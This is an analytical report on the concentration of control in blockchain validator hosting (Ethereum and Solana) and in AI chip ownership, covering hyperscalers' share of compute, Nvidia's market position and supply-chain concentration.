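With a million validators and 709 on each machine, about 470 machines going offline would take a third of the validators offline, which is enough to stop Ethereum from finalising new blocks.

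The sample wasn't random. The Zurich node found 132,443 of the located validators, and the other three nodes missed 93,854 of those. The method can't detect validators on nodes that relay all 64 channels, and it works less well for operators who send their votes through several machines. The researchers had no list of true locations to check against, so they tested whether validators on the same machine appeared to belong together, for example because the same address had paid their deposits. On 94 percent of machines, they did.

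The machine with 19,390 validators could distort the sample, since it accounts for 12 percent of all the validators the study located. But if that machine was in the cloud, excluding it only lowers the cloud share from 90 to about 89 percent. Using different data, *Exploring Correlation Patterns in the Ethereum Validator Network* (2024) also found signs that large operators rely on public clouds more than small ones do.

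The geographical results are less reliable. Only 12 percent of the located validators were in North America, whereas *GPoS* (2025) puts 27 percent of Ethereum's stake in the United States alone and 19 percent in the Netherlands.

### Hosting from 2019 to 2026

Ethereum nodes were hosted in the cloud before the network switched to proof of stake. Abrosimova (2019) reported that Chainstack, a blockchain services company, found 62 percent of nodes in the cloud. Ovezik and colleagues collected figures for August 2022 on Solana and Avalanche, a smaller proof-of-stake network. One company hosted 72 percent of Avalanche's stake, so it could have halted the network alone.

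Two counts from 2026 cover where Ethereum nodes are hosted. In *Ethereum After the Merge*, Neumueller mapped the nodes for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which infers the type of host from the network each internet address belongs to. According to LCX, a cryptocurrency exchange, 64 percent were in cloud or enterprise facilities and 36 percent were on residential connections. Costa Hackspacher and colleagues matched the addresses of 6,934 nodes against lists from fourteen cloud companies. The lists omit smaller clouds, so their figure for cloud hosting is a minimum.

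| Date | What was counted | In the cloud | Largest hosts |
|---|---|---:|---|
| September 2019 | 8,933 Ethereum nodes | 62% | Amazon, about 25% |
| August 2022 | Solana stake | | Three hosts, over 50% together |
| August 2022 | Avalanche stake | at least 72% | One host, 72% |
| May 2024 | Ethereum machines with validators | about 50% | Comcast (home internet), 6% |
| May 2024 | 161,057 Ethereum validators | about 90% | Amazon, 19% |
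| June 2026 | 6,934 Ethereum nodes | at least 47% | Hetzner 17%, Amazon 12%, OVH 11% |
| 2026 | 8,522 Ethereum nodes | 64% | |

Personal computers improved a great deal between 2019 and 2026, but the number of Ethereum nodes that researchers found and the share of them in the cloud hardly changed. The studies' methods differ too much to rule out a modest shift in either direction, but their results show no sign of a large move to home hardware.

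The mix of hosts may have changed more. Amazon's share of nodes appears to have halved, while the German company Hetzner and the French company OVH now have large shares. Some of this change could come from how the nodes were counted, because the 2026 crawler ran from Germany and probably found nearby machines more easily.

Neither 2026 count shows where the stake is. Only about a quarter of the nodes in the June crawl showed signs of running validators, and the crawl counts a home computer with one validator the same as a server with thousands. The Block's *Cambridge research puts 31% of Ethereum node activity in the US* warns that Ethereum could stall if a third went offline, but that threshold applies to stake, and American nodes may have more or less than 31 percent of it. Neumueller told The Block that, in his personal opinion, the current distribution is healthy.

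### Solana's shrinking validator set

Solana has no equivalent of the 32 ETH unit. Anyone can run a validator, and anyone with SOL, the network's token, can delegate it to a validator in return for part of the rewards. A validator's voting power is the total stake delegated to it, including its own. In *Does Delegation Deliver?*, Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues (2026) followed the network from December 2024 to March 2026.

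The number of active Solana validators fell from 1,397 to 775. Those that left had held very little stake. Throughout, the largest 20 or so held a third of the stake, which is enough to stop the network from confirming transactions. EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026) reports that researchers at Fidelity, an American investment company, again found about 20 validators with a third of the stake in the third quarter of 2026.

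Meanwhile the number of delegators rose from about 450,000 to 600,000. Between 10 and 17 of them controlled a third of the stake. Some of these large accounts belong to exchanges or pools that hold tokens for many customers, so the figure measures who decides where stake goes, not who owns it. The number of validators nearly halved over the same period, but neither change had much effect on how many parties could block the network. Solana therefore does not show the link between participation and decentralisation that the Edinburgh group saw on other proof-of-stake networks.

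A large validator can also decide a close vote on the rules. In September 2026, Solana's validators voted to double the rate at which the creation of new tokens slows. Daodu (2026) reports in *Solana Doubles Its Disinflation* that the proposal passed by 0.33 percentage points after a validator run by Kraken, a cryptocurrency exchange, changed its vote hours before the deadline.

### Hardware and other costs

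Every full node has to receive and check all of a network's transactions, so higher throughput requires more bandwidth, more memory to hold current balances and more storage for the records. Faster blocks and more frequent votes add to this load. Solana schedules a block every 0.4 seconds and all validators are expected to vote on it, whereas Ethereum schedules one every 12 seconds and each validator votes on only one block in 32. As a result, Ethereum takes longer to make a block final, but its designers accepted this to keep home computers in the network.

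Ethereum's requirements have still grown. The full ledger took up 819 gigabytes in August 2022. Current guidance is 32 gigabytes of memory for an ordinary node and 64 for a validator. Costa Hackspacher and colleagues assume at least 2 terabytes of storage for an ordinary node and 4 for a validator. Heimbach and colleagues put the cost of hardware for a full node at under $1,000 in 2024. At the exchange rate in their paper, the 32 ETH needed for a validator was worth about $107,000. Hardware was therefore about 1 percent of the outlay, and halving its price would have made little difference to who could afford a validator.

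The cost of hardware matters more to people who join schemes that accept smaller deposits. EthStaker, a group that supports home stakers, says in *Announcing the DVT Home Staker Program* that many people can't justify buying a machine even when the deposit is smaller, and it offers subsidised hardware in a ten-week trial.

Sokoto and colleagues report that a Solana validator's total costs rose from 2.4 to 2.8 SOL per epoch (about two days). Voting fees made up 2.16 SOL of the total, whatever the validator's size. The rest, mostly for servers, was worth about $55 per epoch, or roughly $800 a month, at both the start and the end of the study. It rose in SOL only because the token's price fell from $221 to $88.

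These costs are about the same for a small validator as for a large one, while revenue grows with stake. Of the validators that left, 78 percent were losing money at the time. A free server would have cut a validator's costs in March 2026 from 2.8 to about 2.2 SOL per epoch. In October 2026 a protocol change replaced Solana's voting fees with a charge of 0.8 SOL per epoch, according to EconoTimes' *Solana (SOL) Validators Face 0.8 SOL Charge Each Epoch Under Alpenglow* (2026). With the same server bill and token price, total costs would be about 1.4 SOL, half the March figure and a larger saving than a free server would have brought. That should help small validators, but they still need enough stake to cover their costs.

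### Cheaper verification

People who expect hardware progress to bring validators back into homes can point to some very small machines. Costa Hackspacher and colleagues cite a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a pack of cards, that runs a full Ethereum node on about 10 watts. They also ran a light client on an even smaller board that used 0.84 watts. A light client checks parts of the chain without storing it, but it gets its data from someone else's full node and can't do a validator's job.

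A newer approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a computer confirm that someone else processed a block correctly without repeating the work. EthStaker expects validators that check such proofs to need much less hardware and to catch up with the network sooner. Somebody still has to produce the proofs, which takes far more computation than checking them.

Solana's requirements may also be lower than commonly thought. EconoTimes' *Solana Co-Founder Says Mainnet Full Node Joined Voting in 10 Seconds* (2026) reports that in November 2026 co-founder Anatoly Yakovenko said a full node had caught up with the network in ten seconds and begun voting over a 5G connection, using less than one processor core of a tablet. But a validator must also build a block and send it to the rest of the network when its turn comes.

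If these methods work at scale, many more people will be able to check the record, and dishonest operators will find it harder to deceive them. They won't gain voting power, which still depends on stake. A better processor also can't remove a home computer's disadvantage on Solana, where validators earn more when their messages reach the others quickly. Many validators have moved to data centres in Frankfurt, near one of the world's largest internet exchanges. Germany's share of Solana's stake rose from 10 to 30 percent during Sokoto and colleagues' study, and Germany and the Netherlands together now have more than a third.

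### What a host can do

A cloud company can switch off the validators on its machines. Ovezik and colleagues point out that it may also be able to access the validators' private keys. With the keys, it could sign conflicting blocks or steal rewards. Switching validators off is simpler, but it halts Solana or Ethereum only if the share switched off exceeds the one-third threshold.

Hetzner removed Solana nodes from its servers in 2022, and the network kept running. Solana also kept running when Amazon's cloud had a large outage in October 2025, since it has had no reported major outage since February 2024, according to the Fidelity findings in EconoTimes. Amazon hosted 19 percent of the Ethereum validators whose locations were identified in 2024. If that share was typical of all validators and had not grown much, losing them would not have stopped Ethereum from finalising blocks.

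Lynham and Goodell (2025), in *Decentralization*, interviewed seven people who run validators, mainly on Cosmos, a family of linked blockchains. One recalled data-centre outages that had stopped some smaller chains because too many of their validators were in the same place. Another cited Hetzner's hostility to cryptocurrency as an example of the risk, but said people still used the company. The June 2026 crawl supports this, since Hetzner hosted more Ethereum nodes than any other company on the researchers' lists.

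### Why operators make the same choices

Operators know about these risks and have reasons to accept them. One told Lynham and Goodell in an interview that Hetzner was hard to compete with because it was cheap and well run, and that on economic grounds everybody should host there. Reliability matters especially on Ethereum, where validators that go offline can lose part of their deposit. Another operator complained that customers choose the validator with the lowest commission (the share of rewards it keeps) and won't pay extra for one in an unusual location. Some networks, however, press their validators to use other hosts.

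Seven interviews and a survey with 35 responses, 14 of them incomplete, can't establish how common these views are. But Solana's records also show that price matters. Sokoto and colleagues found that a validator's chance of gaining stake within one epoch was 47 percent on average and 19 percentage points higher after it cut its commission. Approval by the Solana Foundation, the non-profit that supports the network, had an even stronger association with growth. Over the whole study, a typical validator's chance of gaining stake was 61 percent with approval and 29 percent without it.

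The Foundation runs a programme that pays new validators' voting costs and matches part of their stake for a year. Another programme, run by DoubleZero, sends stake to validators in places with few of them, such as São Paulo and Singapore. Such programmes can spread validators out, but they also make validators dependent on whoever pays. In Lynham and Goodell's survey, 76 percent of respondents said that support from a foundation or similar body usually or always decided whether a network was profitable for them. One interviewee doubted that validators with such support could be independent, and another said they were afraid to vote against the team behind a network.

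On Solana, 71 percent of the validators that left had once received support from the Solana Foundation and became unprofitable after losing it. In November 2026, a group called Layer33 asked the Foundation to pause its weekly removals of validators from its delegation programme, which had more than 10 million SOL to delegate, according to EconoTimes' *Layer33 Asks Solana Foundation to Pause Weekly Validator Exit Batches* (2026).

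## The world's stock of AI chips and who owns it

Hardware matters more directly in AI than on Ethereum or Solana, because a company with more chips can train larger models or serve more users. Ownership of AI chips is therefore a more direct test of whether growth spreads control over compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of these chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and it reached roughly 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025.

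Ownership became more concentrated during the last two years of that growth. According to Epoch AI, the combined share of the stock held by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the data-centre owners known as hyperscalers, rose from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025.

### Counting chips from company accounts

Chip companies rarely publish exact sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number of chips sold from the companies' reported revenue and outside estimates of chip prices. Epoch AI then divides those chips among buyers. Nvidia says its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts split that half by company. For example, they attributed about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024 to Microsoft, or 21 percent of its data-centre revenue.

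Epoch AI checks these splits against each company's capital expenditure (capex), its spending on buildings and equipment. Analysts had attributed about 11 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Meta. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capex during a rapid AI build-out. Epoch AI thought this unlikely, so it raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13 percent.

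Another adjustment allows for bulk discounts. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that hyperscalers pay 5 to 10 percent less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, each of their dollars buys (1 − hd)/(1 − d) times as many chips as it would at the average price. With h at one half, the result is between 1.03 and 1.06, so Epoch AI raises the hyperscalers' chip counts by 3 to 6 percent. Epoch AI counts all the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves as those companies' property through 2025, because it knows of no significant deliveries to outside buyers before then.

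Epoch AI converts chips to H100e using their peak 8-bit operations per second. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100e, and a million Nvidia A100s, from the generation before the H100, count as about 320,000.

Peak speed is a poor measure of a chip's performance on some kinds of work, such as running a model, which also depends on the chip's memory and how quickly chips can exchange data. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit speed grew 2.6-fold. H100e therefore understates how much more AI the newest chips can run than older ones. It may also misstate ownership shares if some companies have more of the newest chips than others.

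The count also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which would add to the hyperscalers' share, and Nvidia's own inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, often to a firm that assembles servers, so they may not run in a data centre until weeks or months later. It doesn't subtract retired chips. For a given type of chip in a given quarter, most of its 90 percent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. It is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

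### Six times the compute and a smaller share

Epoch AI's median estimates add up to about 2.5 million H100e sold by the end of March 2024. Multiplying the totals by each owner's share gives that owner's approximate holdings at each date.

| | First quarter 2024 | Fourth quarter 2025 | Growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| World stock (H100e) | 2.5 million | 20 million | 8-fold |
| Five hyperscalers | 1.6 million (63%) | 14.2 million (71%) | 9-fold |
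| Everyone else | 0.9 million (37%) | 5.8 million (29%) | 6-fold |

Growth put more compute in the hands of owners outside the top five, but it did not reduce the top five's share of the total, at least in this period. The other owners had about six times as much compute at the end of 2025 as they had seven quarters earlier, enough for work that would have been beyond them before. The top five's holdings grew ninefold over the same period.

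Even the sixfold increase is hard to interpret, because "everyone else" is a changing group. CoreWeave went from 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 to about 520,000 two years later. The group's total doesn't show how many owners, such as small laboratories, added no chips in those years.

The hyperscalers acquired about 72 percent of the compute added between the two dates. If they kept acquiring that share of new compute, their share of the total stock would level off at about 72 percent. It can rise much further only if they acquire a larger share of new chips than they averaged in 2024 and 2025.

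Epoch AI has also published lower figures, with the five companies' share rising from about 60 percent at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds. Both versions draw on the same database and count the same companies, so the difference most likely comes from a revision of the underlying estimates. At the end of 2025 the gap is about four percentage points, or 0.8 million H100e, roughly what CoreWeave owns. The trend is nearly the same in both versions, with the hyperscalers' share rising by seven or eight points while everyone else's compute still grows more than sixfold.

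The incomplete data for the starting stock are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, around 2023 for Google and in 2024 for other designers, so the early stock omits some chips that Google and Amazon had already made for themselves. If those came to 200,000 H100e, the hyperscalers' starting share would have been about 66 percent, and the rise would shrink to five percentage points. Counting missing older chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei could instead lower the starting share and make the rise larger.

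### The largest owners

Google owns about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The table combines that figure with estimates for other owners and has no separate category for chips smuggled into China.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100e | Share of world stock |
|---|---:|---:|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | 9.2 million | 46% |
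| Chinese companies together | 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% |
| SpaceX (the former xAI) | 0.55 million | 3% |
| All others | 3.4 million | 17% |

No company owns more than Google, which has a quarter of the world's AI chips, so it takes three or four owners to pass half of the stock. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of concentration is at least 0.115, about what nine equal owners would give, and it is higher if the other four hyperscalers' holdings are unequal. Google's share is well short of a majority, but it is already far more than most rivals can expect to buy.

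According to Epoch AI, the last row of the table includes dozens of neoclouds, research laboratories, and businesses that buy their own chips for privacy or control. It also includes many "sovereign AI" projects, Nvidia's name for investments that governments outside the United States support, though companies own most of them. These projects brought in about 15 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom.

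Epoch AI has no full breakdown of this group, but compute appears to be concentrated among a few neoclouds. CoreWeave cites an outside estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen in the United States and Europe combined. CoreWeave is also one of the few smaller owners with detailed public accounts. It disclosed 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, but only megawatts during 2025. Epoch AI therefore estimated how many chips it added by dividing the added power by the estimated consumption of each new type of chip. At typical rental prices, the resulting fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion. CoreWeave's working compute roughly tripled that year, so it kept pace with the world's stock while many smaller owners probably fell behind.

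### Why the largest buyers gained ground

Hyperscalers began the AI boom with profitable businesses that could pay for chips. Between mid-2023 and early 2026, their combined capex grew by about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow by about 23 percent, according to Epoch AI. Capex started well below cash flow, so they could raise it quickly for almost three years before cash from their existing businesses ran short.

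Each dollar buys about 49 percent more performance each year, so a 70 percent rise in spending buys about 2.5 times as much compute as the year before (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown at about the same annual rate since 2024. The comparison is rough because capital spending also pays for buildings and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. A university with a flat budget can buy only 49 percent more compute each year, so its share of new compute falls by about 40 percent a year.

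The hyperscalers' cash advantage is shrinking. If the trends up to early 2026 continue, their combined capex will exceed their operating cash flow around the third quarter of that year. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capex, had already fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year (The Next Web, 2026). The Decoder reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, raised $85 billion by selling shares, and FactSet (2026) describes all five companies turning to debt, share sales or large leases. They increasingly have to raise outside money, as smaller firms do, but all five were still profitable in early 2026, which should help them get better terms.

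Buyers with money can also order early. Small companies can benefit from this too. CoreWeave ordered $100 million worth of H100s in the summer of 2022 and was renting them out by early 2023. Hyperscalers order far more. By August 2024 Google had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, worth about $15 billion, although Nvidia sold few chips of that generation until the last months of the year. By January 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had each ordered at least $10 billion worth. Overheating server racks later delayed or ended some of these orders.

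Ordering early matters most when chips are scarce. Sevilla estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI models' output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Even during a shortage, Nvidia has a reason to keep some chips from its biggest customers, because it doesn't want a few powerful buyers to dominate its market. It invests in neoclouds for the same reason, and at least some of them may get new chips as early as the hyperscalers do.

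Chips are useless without electricity and a building. At the end of 2025 CoreWeave probably had about 79,000 GPUs waiting for power, worth over $2 billion at $30,000 or more each. Its managers said they had installed more than 50,000 of Nvidia's newest chips within weeks of getting access to finished sites, so buildings and power seem to have been the bottleneck. Oracle secured sites early, leasing over 2 gigawatts of American data-centre capacity between November 2023 and January 2025, more than any other company, according to SemiAnalysis. It pays nothing on such leases until the developer hands over the completed site.

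The evidence that power favours the largest owners is indirect, since CoreWeave more than doubled its capacity in 2025. But the biggest sites have kept up with the whole stock's growth. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year.

The hyperscalers own about 60 percent of the compute in Nvidia chips but 71 percent of all AI compute, because they also have in-house chips. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPUs provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100e and about a fifth of the world's stock. Smaller firms compete with hyperscalers for Nvidia's output, but very few can commission a chip of their own.

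### Signs of change in 2026

Epoch AI's published ownership shares stop at the end of 2025, but Nvidia's revenue figures give some idea of what has happened since. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, the five hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell to slightly over 50 percent, and Nvidia said its other customers had led the growth. Epoch AI uses 53 percent for that quarter, compared with more than 55 percent for the previous year as a whole, but one quarter is too short to establish a trend.

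Some AI developers have also begun to buy hardware they used to rent. Anthropic ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs in late 2025 and early 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to own 10 to 20 percent of the year's production if forecasts hold. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) describes the leading AI laboratories as "becoming hyperscalers". Purchases like these would lower the five companies' share, but the compute would go to other very large companies.

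TPU production favours Google for now. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, quarterly TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e. The third-quarter shipments equal a tenth of the world stock at the end of 2025, and most of them presumably went to Google.

The amount of new AI compute sold worldwide each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5-fold a year. If it keeps growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow about 2.5-fold a year too.

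### Access for smaller firms and universities

There is little evidence on smaller firms, and the best-documented difference is that neoclouds pay 5 to 10 percent more than hyperscalers. That gap matters to a company with narrow margins, but it can't explain why some firms' holdings are ten or a hundred times larger than others'. Budgets and early access to chips and sites must explain most of the difference in holdings.

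Universities have very little of this hardware. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 percent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) also found a median of four GPUs among accepted papers on large general-purpose models, though the mean was 46 because a few papers used very large clusters. Four A100s have a combined peak speed of about 1.3 H100e.

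Researchers' equipment has improved slowly. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined papers from leading conferences on language processing. Among papers that reported a number of GPUs, the share using one or two fell from 49.5 percent in 2020 to 35.9 percent in 2025. Only 11.7 percent used nine or more in 2025. The A100 was the most common class of chip from 2023 through 2025, even though the H100's generation made up about 95 percent of the AI chips Nvidia sold in 2024. Papers with authors from industry reported more computing capacity, even after the study controlled for year, conference and topic. These counts exclude the compute researchers use when they query a company's model over the internet.

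Between 2014 and 2023, the American universities with the most research activity accounted for about 71 percent of users and three-quarters of computing time on the country's shared public computing resources, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. Cloud companies also give researchers free credits, but Marciniak warns that relying on these credits may steer research towards topics that suit the companies' platforms.

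Researchers can do some influential work with a few GPUs, but building leading models takes more. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* found highly cited papers from institutions with modest hardware, although more compute seemed to give an advantage. Companies produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, and Epoch AI identified none from a university.

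## Nvidia, its suppliers and its rivals

Most of the AI chips that these owners compete for come from Nvidia, an American company that designs processors and pays other firms to manufacture them. Growing demand has made it very profitable. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 73.4 to 74.8 percent.

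Epoch AI estimates that during the same boom, Nvidia's share of the world's cumulative AI compute capacity fell from 100 percent in early 2022 to 65 percent at the end of 2025, when Google was second with 18 percent.

### What the market shares count

The starting figure of 100 percent makes the fall in Nvidia's share look larger than it was, because Epoch AI's earliest data cover only Nvidia and leave out the TPUs that Google was already making. Some of the later decline is probably real, and it seems to have continued. Nvidia's revenue grew by 20 percent in the quarter to October 2026, while TPU shipments doubled in roughly the same period. Nvidia's capacity grew faster than its revenue, since each new generation of chips provides more computing power per dollar, but the gap between 20 percent growth and a doubling is wide.

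*Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, puts a single firm's share of AI chips at about 86 percent. The paper's table presents this as a 2025 market figure from analysts' estimates and doesn't specify whether it refers to revenue or to the number of chips.

A likely reason 86 percent is so much higher than 65 percent is that the analysts left out chips that companies make for themselves. Without Google's 18 percent, Nvidia's share of the remaining capacity is 65/82, or 79 percent. It reaches 86 percent if another six points are excluded, which Amazon's in-house chips could account for. The difference in dates can't explain the gap, because if Nvidia's cumulative share was still falling in 2025, its share of the capacity sold that year must have been below 65 percent.

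Price differences could also explain much of the gap. A gross margin of 75 percent means that Nvidia charges about four times what its products cost to make, whereas Google and Amazon get their own chips for much less. If every other chip cost half as much as Nvidia's for the same capacity, Nvidia would account for 65 percent of capacity and 79 percent of spending. The 86 percent figure better describes the options of a company that wanted to buy its own AI chips in 2025, because Google rented TPUs to the public but had hardly begun to sell them.

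### Rivals that are also customers

Nvidia's main challengers are chips designed by or for the hyperscalers, its largest customers. Designing an advanced chip costs so much up front that it pays off only for a buyer that needs very many. If, for example, the design costs $2 billion and each chip then costs $10,000 less than Nvidia's equivalent, the buyer breaks even at 200,000 chips. Google easily needs that many and CoreWeave might, but a university with only a few GPUs never will.

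The hyperscalers own about 60 percent of the compute in Nvidia's chips but 71 percent of the total, so they must own roughly nine-tenths of the compute in other makers' chips. When those chips replace Nvidia's, chipmaking becomes more competitive but ownership of compute becomes more concentrated, unless the new makers sell to buyers other than the hyperscalers.

The table illustrates this with a case in which Google takes another 15 percentage points of capacity from Nvidia. It gives the HHI on the 10,000-point scale and counts only Nvidia and Google, because other makers would add at most 300 points.

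| Case | Nvidia's share of capacity | HHI among makers | Hyperscalers' share of ownership |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| End of 2025 | 65% | 4,550 | 71% |
| Google gains 15 points and keeps the chips | 50% | 3,590 | 77% |
| Google gains 15 points and sells the extra chips to smaller owners | 50% | 3,590 | 62% |

Google's 2026 sales to Anthropic are a step towards the last row, although Anthropic is a large buyer. Anyone using Nvidia's declining share as evidence of dispersal would have to find out who received the rival chips.

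Nvidia can also earn money from custom chips. NVLink, its technology for joining many processors into one machine, used to work mainly with Nvidia's own hardware. Through its NVLink Fusion programme, Nvidia now offers it to companies that design their own processors. The company's results announcement, reprinted as TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*, describes a deeper partnership of this kind with the chip designer MediaTek. A hyperscaler that joins the programme uses its own processors instead of Nvidia's but still depends on Nvidia for the connections.

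### Up the supply chain

Nvidia and its rivals rely on many of the same suppliers. Akimitsu measures concentration at each step with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) and compares the results with 1,800, the level above which American competition agencies call a market highly concentrated.

Engineers lay out a chip with specialised software, known as electronic design automation. Three companies have 74 percent of that market. A factory then prints the circuits onto silicon. Printing the most advanced chips needs extreme ultraviolet light machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Taiwan has 92 percent of leading-edge chip production.

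The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside it and supply it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make all of it. The largest of the three has about 57 percent of the market, and the index of 4,174 implies that the other two have a little over a fifth each. Advanced packaging then joins the memory and the processor into a working unit. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90 percent of this packaging.

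| Step | Leading share | HHI | Same HHI as this many equal firms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

On the same scale, cloud computing scores 1,410 and the use of leading AI models about 1,150. Akimitsu concludes that public debate focuses on the least concentrated part of the industry. Both low figures are proxies, however. The cloud figure uses revenue instead of computing capacity, and the model figure comes from a single service that routes customers' requests to different developers.

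The packaging figure depends on how narrowly one defines the market. It covers CoWoS, a process TSMC developed, so TSMC would be expected to dominate it. A measure that included rival packaging methods would be lower. Akimitsu defends the narrow definition on the grounds that buyers have no ready substitute, since a chip designed for one process can't quickly move to another. Chips can move over several years, however, and Nvidia has announced plans to expand capacity with two packaging specialists, Amkor and Siliconware.

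In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) build a network of about 9,700 organisations linked by business relationships. They started from 36 model developers, ran monthly web searches and had a language model extract the relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. An index based on such a network comes out far below Akimitsu's because it counts relationships, and a minor partnership counts as much as a chip order worth billions. If Nvidia took part in 5 percent of all the relationships, it would add only 25 points to the index.

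The network also has its densest coverage around the 36 developers, a list that does not include ASML, TSMC or the three memory makers. Public documents omit private deals. The network is useful for tracing who depends on whom, but Akimitsu's market shares are better evidence of how few suppliers a chip designer can turn to.

A dominant supplier can hurt its customers by raising prices or by failing to deliver. Akimitsu separates the two with a standard result from economics. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 percent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ percent. Gallium, a metal that China produces almost alone, makes up a tiny share of a chip's cost, so even a tenfold price increase would barely change that cost. But a factory that needs gallium and can't get any has to stop.

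Memory is a much larger part of the cost, so its price matters as well. If it made up 40 percent of production costs and its price rose by 30 percent, a finished system would cost 12 percent more to make. Nvidia forecasts that its gross margin will fall to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter after October 2026, which means production costs per dollar of sales will rise by 11 to 15 percent. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs have led Nvidia to revise its pricing for the following year. Suppliers therefore seem to be taking a little more of the proceeds, though Nvidia still keeps most of them.

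Nvidia protects itself by ordering far ahead. Its memory commitments alone had reached $160 billion by August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. The next quarter, its total supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's production costs were about $29 billion that quarter, so the commitments would cover more than three years of production at that rate.

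Few rivals could sign orders of that size. A new chip designer with a good product may still have to wait behind Nvidia for memory and packaging. The commitments are also a risk for Nvidia, which would owe suppliers enormous sums if demand collapsed.

### Nvidia's leverage over its customers

When chips are scarce, Nvidia can decide who gets them first. The first racks of Vera Rubin, its newest platform, were running by November 2026 at Google, Microsoft, Oracle and two neoclouds, CoreWeave and Nebius. The neoclouds are a fraction of the others' size, so Nvidia evidently doesn't fill orders strictly from the largest down. Early delivery can determine whether a neocloud wins a contract from an AI developer, but it matters much less in a surplus like the one that appeared in late November.

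Nvidia's software keeps customers with the company for longer. AI developers have written large amounts of code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to another company's chips means adapting and retesting that code. If this costs $5 million, a firm that spends $10 million on chips would need a rival to charge half as much to recover the cost, while a firm that spends $10 billion would need only a 0.05% discount. Switching is therefore harder for smaller buyers than for the hyperscalers, which can also afford their own engineers.

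Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, argues that Nvidia's strength lies in the systems, software and supply chain around its chips, and was never mainly the chips themselves. Huang, the co-founder and chief executive, resigned on 12 November 2026. Five days later the company raised its growth forecast for the next financial year from 70 to about 75 percent, and its finance chief and interim head, Colette Kress, said that supply agreements ran to the end of the decade. Kerravala takes this as early support, but a few days without Huang are a weak test because Nvidia's products take years to plan.

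Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where many developers publish and download open-weight models. Nvidia says the purchase will make AI more open and accessible. The deal would give the largest chip vendor control of a main distribution channel for these models, including those run on rivals' hardware.

### Financing the neoclouds

Neoclouds have to pay for chips before earning anything from them. Lenders are more willing to fund the purchase if a customer has already agreed to rent the machines. Nvidia invests in neoclouds and can also act as that customer by leasing their capacity. The neocloud then borrows against the lease to buy Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia records the payment as revenue.

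*Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) cites company figures of $102 billion in cloud and data-centre lease commitments, including $32 billion directly with neoclouds. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, points out that neoclouds design no competing chips, so every dollar of their growth is potentially a dollar for Nvidia. The hyperscalers spend more but are trying to replace Nvidia's products.

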